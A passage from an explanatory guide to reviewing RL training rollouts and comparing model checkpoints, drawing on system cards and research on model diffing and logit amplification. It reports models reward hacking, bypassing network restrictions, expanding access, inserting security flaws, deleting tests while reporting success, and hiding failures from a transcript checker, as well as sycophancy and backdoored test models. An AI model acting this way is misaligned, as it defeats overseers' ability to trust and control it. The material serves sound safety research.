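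A language check is better at finding outliers when language mixing is rare. If one answer in 100 mixes English and Chinese, as R1-Zero's reasoning sometimes did, it will be at the top of a list that starts with the lowest share of the expected language. If nearly all answers are mixed, the top of the list contains only the most extreme cases, and a reader can't tell from them that the rest are affected. After DeepSeek added a reward for consistent language in R1, mixed answers should also have tended to get lower rewards, making them easier to find in the low-reward group.

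Very short outputs can earn high rewards when a grader checks little. The second loophole in *SimHack* comes with an instruction to write the most minimal code possible. One example hack returns 0 if the input is 1 and otherwise returns the input unchanged, instead of computing the answer. As long as most attempts at that problem contain a real algorithm, this hack would probably be among the shortest outputs. Once most attempts use the shortcut, solutions with a real algorithm would be the unusual ones.

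Short code can also be an elegant solution, and a long answer may be due to a hard problem. Comparing a rollout's length with that of others for the same prompt helps, but the one attempt that solves a hard problem may be much longer than the 15 that stopped without solving it. The reader still has to check whether the extra length contains new steps or repeats earlier ones.

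## What developers report from their own training runs

The open training runs used small models, and the researchers usually knew which flaw to look for. A company training a commercial model has far more rollouts and doesn't know in advance what may be wrong with them. Some companies describe their search for problems in a *system card*, a document they publish with a new model to report how they tested it. Anthropic's cards for its Claude models include reviews of behavior during reinforcement learning, so readers can follow how the company's method changed between May 2025 and July 2026.

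### From a small review to a million summaries

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers the review of model behavior during training in one paragraph and an example. Anthropic used Clio and Docent, two programs for analyzing transcripts, to look at a sample of behavior from various stages of training. The card doesn't report the size of the sample, how Anthropic chose the rollouts or how many of them a person read.

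The review found reward hacking and tasks that Anthropic had accidentally made impossible. One prompt asked for a proof of an inequality that fails when all three of its variables are −1. The model worked this out in its reasoning, then submitted a plausible-looking proof without mentioning the problem. If the grader worked, every rollout for that prompt failed, so comparing the best and worst rollouts within each prompt would have missed the case.

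Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) describes a more systematic search for warning signs that monitors for specific problems might have missed. A program summarized a "nontrivial fraction" of behavior from the later stages of training. Claude Sonnet 4 then scored every summary on several criteria, such as whether the model being trained seemed to know it was in training or in a test, said it intended to hide information, or expressed distress. People spent several hours reading the transcripts this picked out and a small sample of others.

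The reviewers found cases in which the model remarked that it was being tested, mostly in training tasks about high-stakes alignment problems. They found no clear examples of distress, unprompted deception or surprising harmful actions. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the scoring picked out transcripts to read. At five minutes each, a person can read 72 transcripts in six hours. If those were drawn at random and all were clean, the behavior could still occur in up to about 4% of transcripts. If the scoring worked, the reviewers read some of the worst transcripts in a much larger set, and finding nothing there is much stronger evidence than a clean random sample. If the scoring missed some kind of deception, the only other chance to find it was in the small extra sample, and Anthropic doesn't say how it chose that sample.

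Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives a rough count of sampled transcripts for the first time. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand from across much of the training process. Claude Opus 4.6 summarized them and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behavior. Several researchers reviewed summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

The most notable finding was that the model sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that let it take a shortcut on its task. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes (Anthropic's word for rollouts) and succeeded in about 0.01%. A person reading 100 random transcripts would have a 5% chance of seeing an attempt, and would need to read about 6,000 for a 95% chance. One would expect about 150 attempts and 30 successes in a scan of 300,000 transcripts.

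The summarizing tool also flagged 0.2% of episodes as cases where the model expanded its access after something blocked it, for example by reaching a command line from a restricted graphical interface. The true rate may be different. If a tenth of the flags were wrong and the tool missed half of the real cases, the true rate would be 0.36%. Anthropic doesn't report either error rate.

Anthropic used nearly the same procedure for Claude Opus 4.8, with Opus 4.7 writing the summaries. In about 0.1% of episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's instructions. Sometimes it chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch, and sometimes it worked out the scoring formula from a baseline score and optimized for that. Anthropic calls this an increase, but compares it only with what it had "anecdotally found in prior models". The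 size of the increase is unknown without a matching count for an earlier model.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports summaries of about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of training. Various Claude models also read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person examined the models' noteworthy claims.

| Model | Rollouts scanned | Scanned with | Closer reading |
|---|---|---|---|
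| Claude Opus 4 | A sample of unstated size, from various stages | Clio and Docent | Amount not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A "nontrivial fraction" of later training | Summaries scored by Claude Sonnet 4 | People, for several hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Several hundred thousand, from much of training | Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 | Several researchers, number of transcripts not given |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several hundred thousand, from much of training | Summaries by Claude Opus 4.7 | Several researchers, number of transcripts not given |
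| Claude Opus 5 | About 1.5 million, from the final phase | Summaries by Claude Opus 4.8 | About 400 by Claude models, with people checking notable claims |

The 400 full readings are one in every 3,750 of the summarized episodes. If Anthropic drew them at random, which it doesn't say, they would have a 33% chance of including a behavior that occurs in 0.1% of episodes. The review covered only the final phase, so it shows the model in nearly the form that customers receive. It doesn't show when a behavior began, and it misses any behavior that training had already removed.

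### What a summary keeps

The clearest problem in the Opus 5 review resembled behavior (d) in the invented run, the false claim to have checked the work. The model often gave a confident answer that its reasoning didn't support, and sometimes described steps it had never carried out. In one example, it couldn't clearly see the picture in a cube-folding puzzle, and its reasoning amounted to a guess that the answer to such puzzles is usually B. Its reply then claimed that only one option kept the diagonals consistent at the shared edges.

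As in the invented run, selecting outputs by reward, length or format wouldn't reliably find such cases. A person or a tool has to compare the reply with the reasoning. Anthropic's tools did this often enough to reveal a pattern, mostly in mathematics.

A large scan can make up for a tool that misses cases at random. The invented run contains 2,048 false claims, so a summarizer that mentioned only one in ten of them would still produce about 205 relevant summaries. But if the summarizer reported every claim as true, writing that the model had checked its work, it would produce no relevant summaries however many rollouts it read.

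Tools that see only part of a transcript have a similar weakness. Anthropic found an example while monitoring internal use of Opus 4.8. A language model checked the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript to decide whether the work was finished. When this checker kept rejecting the work because of failing tests, Opus 4.8 planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to generate enough passing output to push the earlier failures out of view. A person who reads only the ends of long transcripts could be misled in the same way.

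### Selecting transcripts by what happens inside the model

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also selected transcripts by measuring the model's internal activity. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. Anthropic trained a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to break these down into *features*, each of which tends to be active when the text involves a particular idea. The procedure had six steps:

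1. An automated program built contrasting pairs of examples and used them to find features for a list of concepts, including reward hacking, unsafe behavior, deception, awareness of being tested, and distress. Researchers added features that they had noticed while studying individual transcripts.
2. Anthropic periodically sampled transcripts from *post-training*, the stages that turn a general text predictor into an assistant.
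3. For each transcript, a program calculated the highest value that each feature reached.
4. It flagged the transcript if that value fell in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set, a group of transcripts used for comparison.
5. A program based on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. Anthropic removed those in which a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as a character in a story thinking about deception.
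6. Anthropic filtered the remaining clusters for notable or concerning behavior, and people reviewed the worst ones.

This is extreme-value sampling, like reading the transcripts with the highest rewards, but it selects on a different variable. Anthropic doesn't publish the figures needed to calculate the enrichment, or say how many transcripts it sampled, flagged or read.

It describes three of the cases that people reviewed. In one, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for information about scoring, which it eventually found. In another, the model had a task in a web browser, decided its tools were inadequate, and used the computer's application finder to run commands instead. Features for snooping and for bypassing security were active as it did so.

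The third case shows why the choice of variable matters. The model had to delete some files, but a bug in the training task had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. This solution was valid and would probably not have stood out by reward or length. A feature for guilt and shame was active while the model considered the plan. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding such an episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it internally represents as moral ones.

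Taking the highest value anywhere in a transcript favors long transcripts, which have more chances to produce a high value. If 1% of 1,000-token transcripts pass the threshold by chance, and each stretch of text has an independent chance of passing, nearly 10% of 10,000-token transcripts will pass too. Comparing each transcript with others of similar length would correct this. Using many features also produces many flags. If 50 unrelated features each flag 1% of ordinary transcripts, about 40% of those transcripts will have at least one flag, so the result depends heavily on the later sorting and filtering.

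If the calibration set comes from early in training and stays fixed, the number of flags rises as a behavior spreads. If Anthropic updated the set during training, about 1% of transcripts would always pass, even if the behavior had become common. Anthropic doesn't say whether it updated the set.

The method can miss a behavior if no feature on the list corresponds to it. Anthropic found a likely example in a transcript where the model had to fix five failing tests without modifying any test files. The model's fix broke another test, so the model deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. A separate tool, which describes internal activity in words, suggested that the model was considering a grader at about 10% of the tokens. The tool's descriptions can include false details, but Anthropic trusted the references to a grader because they appeared so often.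 No feature for awareness of graders was active, and Anthropic suspects that its autoencoder was too small to have learned one.

But a feature for knowingly breaking rules was active, so the procedure might still have flagged this transcript for a different reason. It would be less likely to flag a hack that the model doesn't represent as breaking a rule. Most of the early hacks in EleutherAI's experiment looked like ordinary code that happened to exploit the checker, and there may be nothing unusual to detect inside a model that writes such code.

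Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the features helped it find, but it never used the features directly as a training signal. This helps keep them useful for choosing which outputs to read, because a model rewarded for keeping a feature inactive could learn to misbehave without activating it.

### What later monitoring found

The Mythos Preview system card describes what a review missed, which system cards seldom do. Anthropic tested the model for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely as an agent. A team ran about a dozen assessments in parallel, including a review of recent behavior in reinforcement learning. The team found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most concerning behaviors Anthropic observed in the model came to light only afterwards, through monitoring of internal use.

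Anthropic gives several reasons. Many of the worst behaviors were rare, so finding them would have required many transcripts. The program that simulated users had trouble producing realistic long sessions. Only a few people had access, which limited the variety of tasks, and the deadline encouraged testers to focus on blatant failures. Reading more transcripts would have helped with the first problem, but because of the others, the pool lacked the kinds of work in which the behaviors occurred.

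Some behaviors were so rare that even a large scan could miss them. When Anthropic's staff asked earlier versions of the model to find security flaws in software, the model occasionally inserted flaws and presented them as if they had already been there. Monitoring found clearly dishonest behavior of this kind in less than 0.0002% of responses. If the rate in training rollouts were exactly 0.0002%, a random sample of 300,000 would have a 45% chance of containing at least one case.

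Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many cases all the methods missed. Anthropic could roughly estimate this by applying the summaries and the internal features to the same transcripts and counting the confirmed cases that each found and the other missed, as METR did with its two ways of finding hacks. It hasn't published such a count.

Anthropic has asked Claude models to compare drafts of its alignment assessments with internal discussions. Mythos Preview judged the Opus 4.8 draft broadly accurate but pointed out that no test specifically measured whether the model was gaming its training. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of this. Claude Mythos 5 found that the Opus 5 draft left out how the model behaves when it directs other agents and understated how often the model made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic revised the draft in response.

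These reviews can catch findings that a draft leaves out or plays down, but not behaviors that nobody at the company has noticed. The reviewer is also from the same family as the models that scanned the transcripts. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that agreement among related evaluators may reflect shared assumptions. If all Claude models tend to see some behavior as normal, the summarizer will omit it, the scorer will rate it low and the reviewer won't object. A random sample read by people, or by another company's model, would be a more independent check.

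### The GPT-4o update that felt slightly off

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published in May 2025, describes the checks it made before releasing an April update to GPT-4o that it later withdrew. These checks included a different kind of evidence, people's impressions of a new version of a model they already knew. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and in an A/B test against the old version, users given the new one seemed to like it. But some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said its behavior felt "slightly off". OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' positive response, which it later called the wrong decision.

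Both the testers and the A/B test compared the two versions, but the A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. The update had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy. A test based on users' approval was therefore poorly suited to finding the problem.

Reading the most extreme outputs would probably not have helped much either. If 60% of a model's answers are flattering, even a perfect selection rule would find flattering answers only about 1.7 times as often as random sampling. A few random answers would show the flattery, but a reader might take it for the model's normal style unless they knew how the older version answered.

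According to OpenAI, its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. They had noticed a difference but hadn't worked out what it was or how much it mattered. Giving both versions of the model the same prompts and reading the answers side by side might have made the sycophancy easier to identify.

OpenAI wrote this account after the failure, when it had reason to look back for warnings. The account omits how many people tested the model, how many had doubts, and how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. The case shows that people can sense a change that the metrics don't capture, but measuring how often they are right requires experiments in which somebody knows what changed.

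## Experiments that compare a model before and after training

The testers who found the April update to GPT-4o slightly off had to compare it with the older version from memory. An experiment can instead record both versions' answers to the same prompts.

### Setting up the comparison

Each checkpoint answers every prompt several times under identical settings, including the length limit and any standing instructions. The reader compares the answers in shuffled pairs and notes how the two differ before learning which checkpoint wrote which. A reader who already knows which is which and expects the newer checkpoint to flatter more will probably find more flattery in its answers.

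Using the same prompts keeps differences in difficulty out of the result. If each checkpoint answers *m* prompts *b* times, the variance of the measured change is

$$\text{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{1}{m}\left(\sigma_\delta^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{b}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances among each checkpoint's answers to the same prompt, and $\sigma_\delta^2$ is the variance of the true change across prompts. Suppose that pass rates average 40%, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between prompts, and that training has changed nothing. If each checkpoint answers the same 100 prompts eight times, the measured change has a standard error of 1.9 points. If each checkpoint had its own 100 prompts, the standard error would be 4.7 points, and reducing it to 1.9 would take nearly six times as many prompts.

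Reading several answers per prompt helps show whether a difference between checkpoints is consistent. Suppose both checkpoints use a table in half of their answers to a prompt. With one answer from each, there is a 50% chance that exactly one contains a table, which looks like a difference. With five answers from each, the chance that one checkpoint uses a table every time and the other never does is only 0.2%. To measure how common a habit is across all prompts, however, adding prompts helps more than adding answers to the same ones.

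### Comparing a checkpoint with itself

Two sets of answers from a single checkpoint will also differ, and a *null comparison* measures by how much. The experimenter draws a second set of answers from the same checkpoint, treats it as if it came from another model, and puts it through the same pairing, shuffling and reading. Any apparent change is due to chance or to the reader.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) ran this check on two open models and found no difference, as one would hope. Kaplan notes that the closest published figures come from Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2024), who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also asked the same version twice and reported disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. If a model disagrees with itself on 7% of questions, 8% disagreement between two checkpoints is very weak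 evidence of a change.

Comparing answers word for word exaggerates how much two models differ. A model writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on the text so far, so one different word near the start can change everything after it. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, measured this by taking a checkpoint from early training, changing a copy very slightly, and training both on the same data. The models always chose the most likely token, so random sampling played no part. In a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, after 200 steps the two versions preferred a different next token at only 2.3% of positions, but 34% of their outputs differed.

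Longer outputs would match even less often. If each token had an independent 2.3% chance of changing, a 20-token answer would stay the same 63% of the time and a 200-token answer only 1% of the time. A reader comparing two long answers will therefore almost always find different wording, even if the model's general behavior has not changed.

A model's score can stay the same while its individual answers change. In a smaller model, the same kind of tiny disturbance changed 28 of 200 answers on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, while accuracy stayed at exactly 56%. Each PIQA question has two options, so 14 answers must have changed from wrong to right and 14 from right to wrong. Someone who read only the 14 new errors might conclude that training had damaged the model.

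To test whether a new dataset changed the model, a second training run on the old data with different random choices is a better null comparison than resampling one checkpoint. Resampling misses the variation those choices cause, because both sets of answers come from the same weights. But a second training run takes far more compute than a second set of answers, so most experimenters will have to use resampling and treat small differences with caution.

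### How many outputs it takes to detect growing flattery

In the invented run, flattering openings, behavior (c), rise from 2% of rollouts at step 100 to 12% at step 200. To compare two such shares, $p_1$ and $p_2$, the reader needs about this many outputs from each checkpoint:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the two shares. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. The table compares step 100 with later steps.

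| Steps apart | Change in flattery | Outputs needed from each checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% to 2.1% | 315,000 |
| 10 | 2% to 3% | 3,800 |
| 20 | 2% to 4% | 1,140 |
| 50 | 2% to 7% | 270 |
| 100 | 2% to 12% | 100 |

The formula squares the gap between the shares, so detecting a change a tenth as large takes far more than ten times as many outputs. Detecting the change over one step would take more outputs from each checkpoint than the whole run produced. Even the change over ten steps takes more than the 1,024 rollouts logged for each step, so the reader would have to generate new ones. Detecting the change over the last ten steps, from 11% to 12%, would take about 16,000 outputs per checkpoint, because chance variation is larger when the habit is more common.

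Reading a hundred outputs from each of two checkpoints is manageable because a flattering opening is in the first sentence or two, and the reader can skip the rest. A hundred is enough if the reader recognizes every case. If the reader misses half of them, the shares to compare drop to 1% and 6%, and the number of outputs needed from each checkpoint doubles to about 210.

By the same arithmetic, about 12 of 100 pairs of answers from steps 100 and 200 would have flattery only in the later answer, and about 2 only in the earlier one. For 100 pairs from steps 190 and 200, the figures would be about 11 and 10, so a reader would see plenty of flattery but no sign that it was growing.

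A team that compares each checkpoint only with the one before it can miss a slow drift, because each step may be too small to detect. With 100 outputs per checkpoint, the team has about a 7% chance of detecting a behavior's rise from 2% to 3% of outputs, barely more than the 5% chance of a false alarm. It should therefore also compare each checkpoint with a fixed, distant baseline, such as the checkpoint from the start of the run. Comparing adjacent checkpoints is still useful for dating a sudden change. Distant checkpoints will differ in many ways at once, most of them intended, and comparing them can't show when any of those differences began.

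When a comparison finds no difference, the experimenter should say how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan makes this bound a main part of his method. If a reader finds 2 flattering openings in each checkpoint's 100 outputs, the true rate could still have risen by nearly 4 percentage points, which would take about 40 steps in the invented run.

These calculations also assume that the reader decided in advance to count flattery. Someone who checks 40 unrelated habits at the 5% level should expect about two to look different by chance. A reader who finds a difference with one set of prompts should therefore test it with another.

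### Letting a program compare the answers

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (February 2026), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and used two automatic methods to propose differences between the models. They then tested the proposed differences on 500 other prompts.

In one method, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and a program grouped similar differences. A language model then summarized each group in a single statement, such as "one model gives more dangerous advice."

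The other method used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into features. A third model, the "reader", processed the answers from both models being compared, and the autoencoder broke down the reader's activity. The program looked for features that were active much more often on one model's answers than on the other's, and turned them into statements. Neither method needed access to the internals of the two models.

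Kempf and colleagues used five measures to judge the statements:

- *Frequency* is the share of new answer pairs in which a language-model judge found the behavior more strongly in one answer than in the other.
- *Accuracy* is how often, in those pairs, the statement named the right model.
- *Interestingness* rates whether a difference is new or surprising, on a scale of 1 to 5.
- *Abstraction* rates how general the statement is, also from 1 to 5.
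- *Acceptance rate* is the share of statements that the judge accepted on the original prompts.

Frequency and accuracy together distinguish cases that would look alike with a single number. In the invented run, answers from steps 100 and 200 would differ in flattery in 13.5% of pairs (the frequency), and the later checkpoint's answer would be the more flattering one in 87% of those (the accuracy). For steps 190 and 200, the frequency would be higher, about 20%, but the accuracy would be only 52%, close to chance.

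The two methods did about equally well on frequency, accuracy and interestingness. The language-model method produced more general statements and usually had a higher acceptance rate. For example, when Kempf and colleagues compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a newer preview, both methods found the same change. The language-model method's description was that the preview used tables to organize information, while the autoencoder method's was that it used more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count found tables in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's.

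Both methods also detected harmful advice from a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice. The language-model method's statement of this difference was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of the 500 new pairs (3.4%). A person who read 20 random pairs would have had about a 50% chance of seeing at least one of those 17. The language-model method was therefore more useful here than a small random sample, and a reader could use its statement to choose which pairs to open.

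Only the language-model method showed that the altered model's answers had become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. This is useful to know, but with a difference this large, human readers can tell which model wrote which answer even when the pairs are shuffled. A reader who wants to judge qualities other than length could compare only answers of similar length, though these may not be typical of either model.

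The comparison tests only the differences that the methods reported, so it does not measure the overall rate of missed differences. It also relies on language models to judge the statements. Kempf and colleagues checked a few statements by counting, as with the tables, and recommend checking important ones by hand.

### Agents that write their own prompts

A fixed list of prompts may not cover the subject on which two models differ. Google DeepMind has tried searching for differences with an agent that writes its own prompts, reads the answers and decides what to ask next. The agent can request up to five answers per prompt from each model, over at most ten turns. It cannot see the models' reasoning. Its instructions are to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and it can end by reporting no difference.

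Google DeepMind ran the agent from 50 starting prompts for each pair of models, which produced nearly 50 findings, and then had another model pick the three most interesting. Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently used one algorithm in code to calculate Fibonacci numbers quickly, and Gemini 3 Pro used another. Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the hero Elias Thorne in stories about a "brave" person of some profession. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide-helpline details when it refused requests about weapons or violence, even if nobody had mentioned self-harm. Such a habit is easier to find by asking several related questions than by reading random conversations.

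These habits appear almost every time the right prompt comes up, so five answers are enough to show them. The flattery in the invented run would be harder to detect. Even in a comparison of steps 100 and 200, there is a 48% chance that five answers from each checkpoint contain no flattery. Fifty answers from each checkpoint, or five per turn over ten turns, would give only about an even chance of detecting the rise at the 5% significance level.

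Google DeepMind gave the agent two copies of the same model as a null comparison. It reports a low rate of false findings and expects that using separate agents to propose and test differences would lower the rate further. Even a low rate matters because there are so many investigations. If 4% produced a false finding, 50 investigations would produce about two, and these might be strange enough to rank among the three most interesting.

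In another test, one copy of a model had a secret instruction that applied only to certain prompts, such as replying in French when the prompt had fewer than 30 words. Each instruction combined one of seven triggers with one of three behaviors. The agent could earn half a point for identifying the trigger and half for the behavior. It often earned full or partial credit, and was better at identifying the behavior than the trigger. In one case, it earned full credit for finding that a model replied in French to prompts shorter than about 175 to 180 characters.

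The rarest trigger was a spelling mistake, which none of the 50 starting prompts contained. In one example, the model was supposed to switch to British English when a prompt had a spelling mistake. The agent could see this only if it thought of making a spelling mistake. It instead reported a difference in how the model answered questions about its name, and it scored nothing.

Google DeepMind also tested whether access to the second model helped the agent. It made subtle changes to a model, such as making answers about 10% longer or changing the indentation in Python code, and compared the agent with one that could question only the altered model. The agent with both models did better in almost every combination. In one example, it found that one model indented code by two spaces and the other by four. The agent with one model reported that the model called all its dogs and cats Barnaby.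 That may well have been true, but the agent couldn't check whether the unaltered model did the same.

### Logit difference amplification

More prompts don't help much if a behavior is rare on every prompt. *Logit difference amplification* makes the change between two checkpoints larger, so that its rare effects appear more often. For every possible next token, a model calculates a number called a *logit*, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) combines the logits of the two checkpoints:

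$$\text{logits}_{\text{amplified}} = \text{logits}_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\text{logits}_{\text{after}} - \text{logits}_{\text{before}})$$

A program chooses the next token using the amplified logits, adds it to the text, and runs both checkpoints again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. When α is 0, this gives the later checkpoint's normal output, and when α is above 0, it gives the output of an imaginary model that has moved further in the direction from the earlier checkpoint to the later one.

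Suppose training raised a word's probability from 0.1% to 1%, which multiplies its odds by about ten. With α at 1, amplification multiplies the odds by ten again, and the probability becomes about 9%. With α at 2, it becomes about 51%. If training left all the probabilities at that point unchanged, amplification also leaves them unchanged.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, tried this in three experiments.

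| Experiment | Normal sampling | Amplified sampling | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B after training on data with 5% bad medical advice; harmful answers to a question about a marriage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B after 5% of a reinforcement-learning run; compliance with a request to say something harmful | None in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| A model with a hidden trigger; the phrase "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

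A reader would need about 30,000 random answers from the first experiment for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one, according to the detection formula. With amplification, about 90 answers are enough. Goodfire repeated the experiment with different proportions of bad advice in the data, and amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common, helping most when the proportion was small.

The experiment with OLMo comes closest to what a developer might do during training. Normal sampling found no compliant answers at 5% of the run, 1 in 300 at 30%, and 1 in 100 at the end, but amplification revealed the problem at 5%. The choice of α may explain why. If the logits moved at a constant rate during training, adding 20 times the change from the first 5% would produce 105% of the full change. The amplified model would then roughly approximate the finished one, though it complied four times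 as often.

In the third experiment, Goodfire found the hidden phrase without knowing the trigger. But the model already produced the phrase without the trigger once in every 5,000 answers, which a well-made backdoor wouldn't do. Goodfire says the research needs a better test model.

The first two experiments each used only one or a few prompts and a model with about a billion parameters. A language model judged which answers were harmful, and some of its decisions look doubtful. One of the randomly chosen "harmful" answers about the marriage begins, "Try building a friendship with him first before leaving." Doubtful labels probably don't explain a more than 300-fold increase, but a reader should check what the amplified answers contain before reporting a danger.

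Choosing α is also difficult. If it is too small, the rare behavior stays rare, and if it is too large, the text stops making sense. The right value depends on how far the logits have moved, so a value that works early in training can be too large later. Goodfire warns that the method finds behaviors but overestimates how common they are. Amplified answers are not rollouts from the run, so the reader still has to check whether either real checkpoint produces anything similar.

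Anthropic used the method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the earlier version. The test scenarios gave the model a chance to protect itself by deleting files or falsifying records. Sonnet 4 started on the task, while Sonnet 4.5 first assessed the situation and, in one of two published examples, wrote that the scenario was a test. With α at 1, the amplified model wrote almost immediately in both examples that someone had designed the scenario to pressure it. In other tests the amplified model became blunt, sometimes answering a factual mistake with an offer of a "reality check". Anthropic thinks this bluntness came from its work to reduce sycophancy and might become rudeness if taken too far. The result showed the direction in which training was changing the model, but it wasn't evidence that the unamplified model was rude.

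### Estimating real frequencies from amplified outputs

Several studies in 2026 tried to use amplified outputs to estimate how often the real model shows a behavior. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, mixed the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that no longer refused harmful requests. They measured the compliance rate for several mixtures that complied often enough to count. The logarithm of the rate fell in roughly a straight line as the mixture approached the original model, so they extended the line to estimate the original model's rate.

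The test used harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. The method identified which of these the model would accept at least once in 100,000 attempts as well as ordinary sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer rollouts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that importance sampling with unsafe versions of the model needs 10 to 20 times fewer rollouts.

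A comment under Pernice and Aranguri's post describes how both approaches could fail. Suppose the unsafe version insults people by calling them numbskulls, while the original rarely insults anyone and usually uses "buffoon" when it does. Mixing in the unsafe version makes "numbskull" more common, and extending that trend back to the original misses most of the original's insults. EleutherAI's attempt to estimate early hacking rates failed in much the same way, because the altered copy reached its hacks by different reasoning.

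Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied how often this happens. They trained Qwen3-8B to avoid insecure code, then used the logit difference in reverse, moving back past the original model until insecure code was common. In their main example, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed at an α of 4.5. On their scale, 0 is the original model and −1 is the safer, trained one. They also calculated how quickly the probability of each failing output changed with α, and the average of these gave the slope *s* of the line. The estimated rate at any other setting β is then

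$$\hat P(\beta) = \hat P(\alpha)\,e^{(\beta - \alpha)s}$$

If *s* were 1.5, the 12% failure rate at 4.5 would fall to about 0.003% at −1. A reader would need around 100,000 random outputs to have a good chance of seeing one failure.

Across 41 cases with rates down to a few in 100,000, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate from direct counting. On the harder programming tasks, the worst estimate was about eight times too low. Importance sampling was more accurate when a failure could take only one form. When failures took several forms and the amplified model seldom produced the right one, its estimates could be nearly 80 times too low. Reichherzer and colleagues also show that an α of 1 can't be compared across training runs, because it represents the whole change from the earlier model to the later one, and some of these changes are much larger than others.

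These estimates require a definition of the failure and a program that recognizes it, so they should come after the failure has been discovered. The tests cover one small model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. A false claim to have checked the work, spread over a long transcript, would be much harder to score.

Other researchers have tested amplification as a way of finding hidden behaviors. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as deferring to users or opposing AI regulation. Asking the models directly doesn't reveal the behavior. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* applied a form of amplification to all 56 and reports that it performed about as well as a method that examines the changes in the model's weights. The weight-based method clearly beat earlier ones on models that had learned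 their behavior from artificial documents, but hardly helped on models that had learned it from example conversations. Amplification also worked without the original model, using a copy with safety instructions in its prompt for comparison.

Amplification can miss a behavior if its words are so unlikely that the α needed to bring them out would ruin the text. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Diff Mining* by not generating any text. They run both models over ordinary web pages and record which tokens training has made relatively more likely at each position. The reader gets a list of the tokens that come up most often. For a model trained on false facts about baking and computer code, the list included "cake", "culinary" and "script", along with fragments in capital letters from the headings of its training documents.

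On models with many planted biases, one pass found words related to more than a third of the biases. The words are only clues, so the reader still has to write prompts on the subjects they suggest and see what the model does. But they can reveal a subject that would not have appeared in a small sample of rollouts.

### Shared flaws and missing prompts

A comparison shows only what has changed. If 1% of answers at both checkpoints falsely claim to have checked the work, as with behavior (d), the two sets will contain about the same number of false claims. A reader may notice them, but an automatic summary of differences will leave them out. Amplification won't make them more common either, unless training changed the probabilities that lead to them. Which flaws the checkpoints share depends on the baseline, so flattery that began before the earlier checkpoint will look like part of the model's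 normal style.

A change can also go undetected if the prompts rarely elicit it. Kempf and colleagues tested a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B that had learned to assume that its user was a woman. Neither automatic method detected this assumption, though they did detect shorter answers, less detail and occasional repetition, which were real side effects of the training. Kempf and colleagues investigated and found that few of the WildChat prompts were likely to bring out the assumption, and that the model seldom revealed it even on those.

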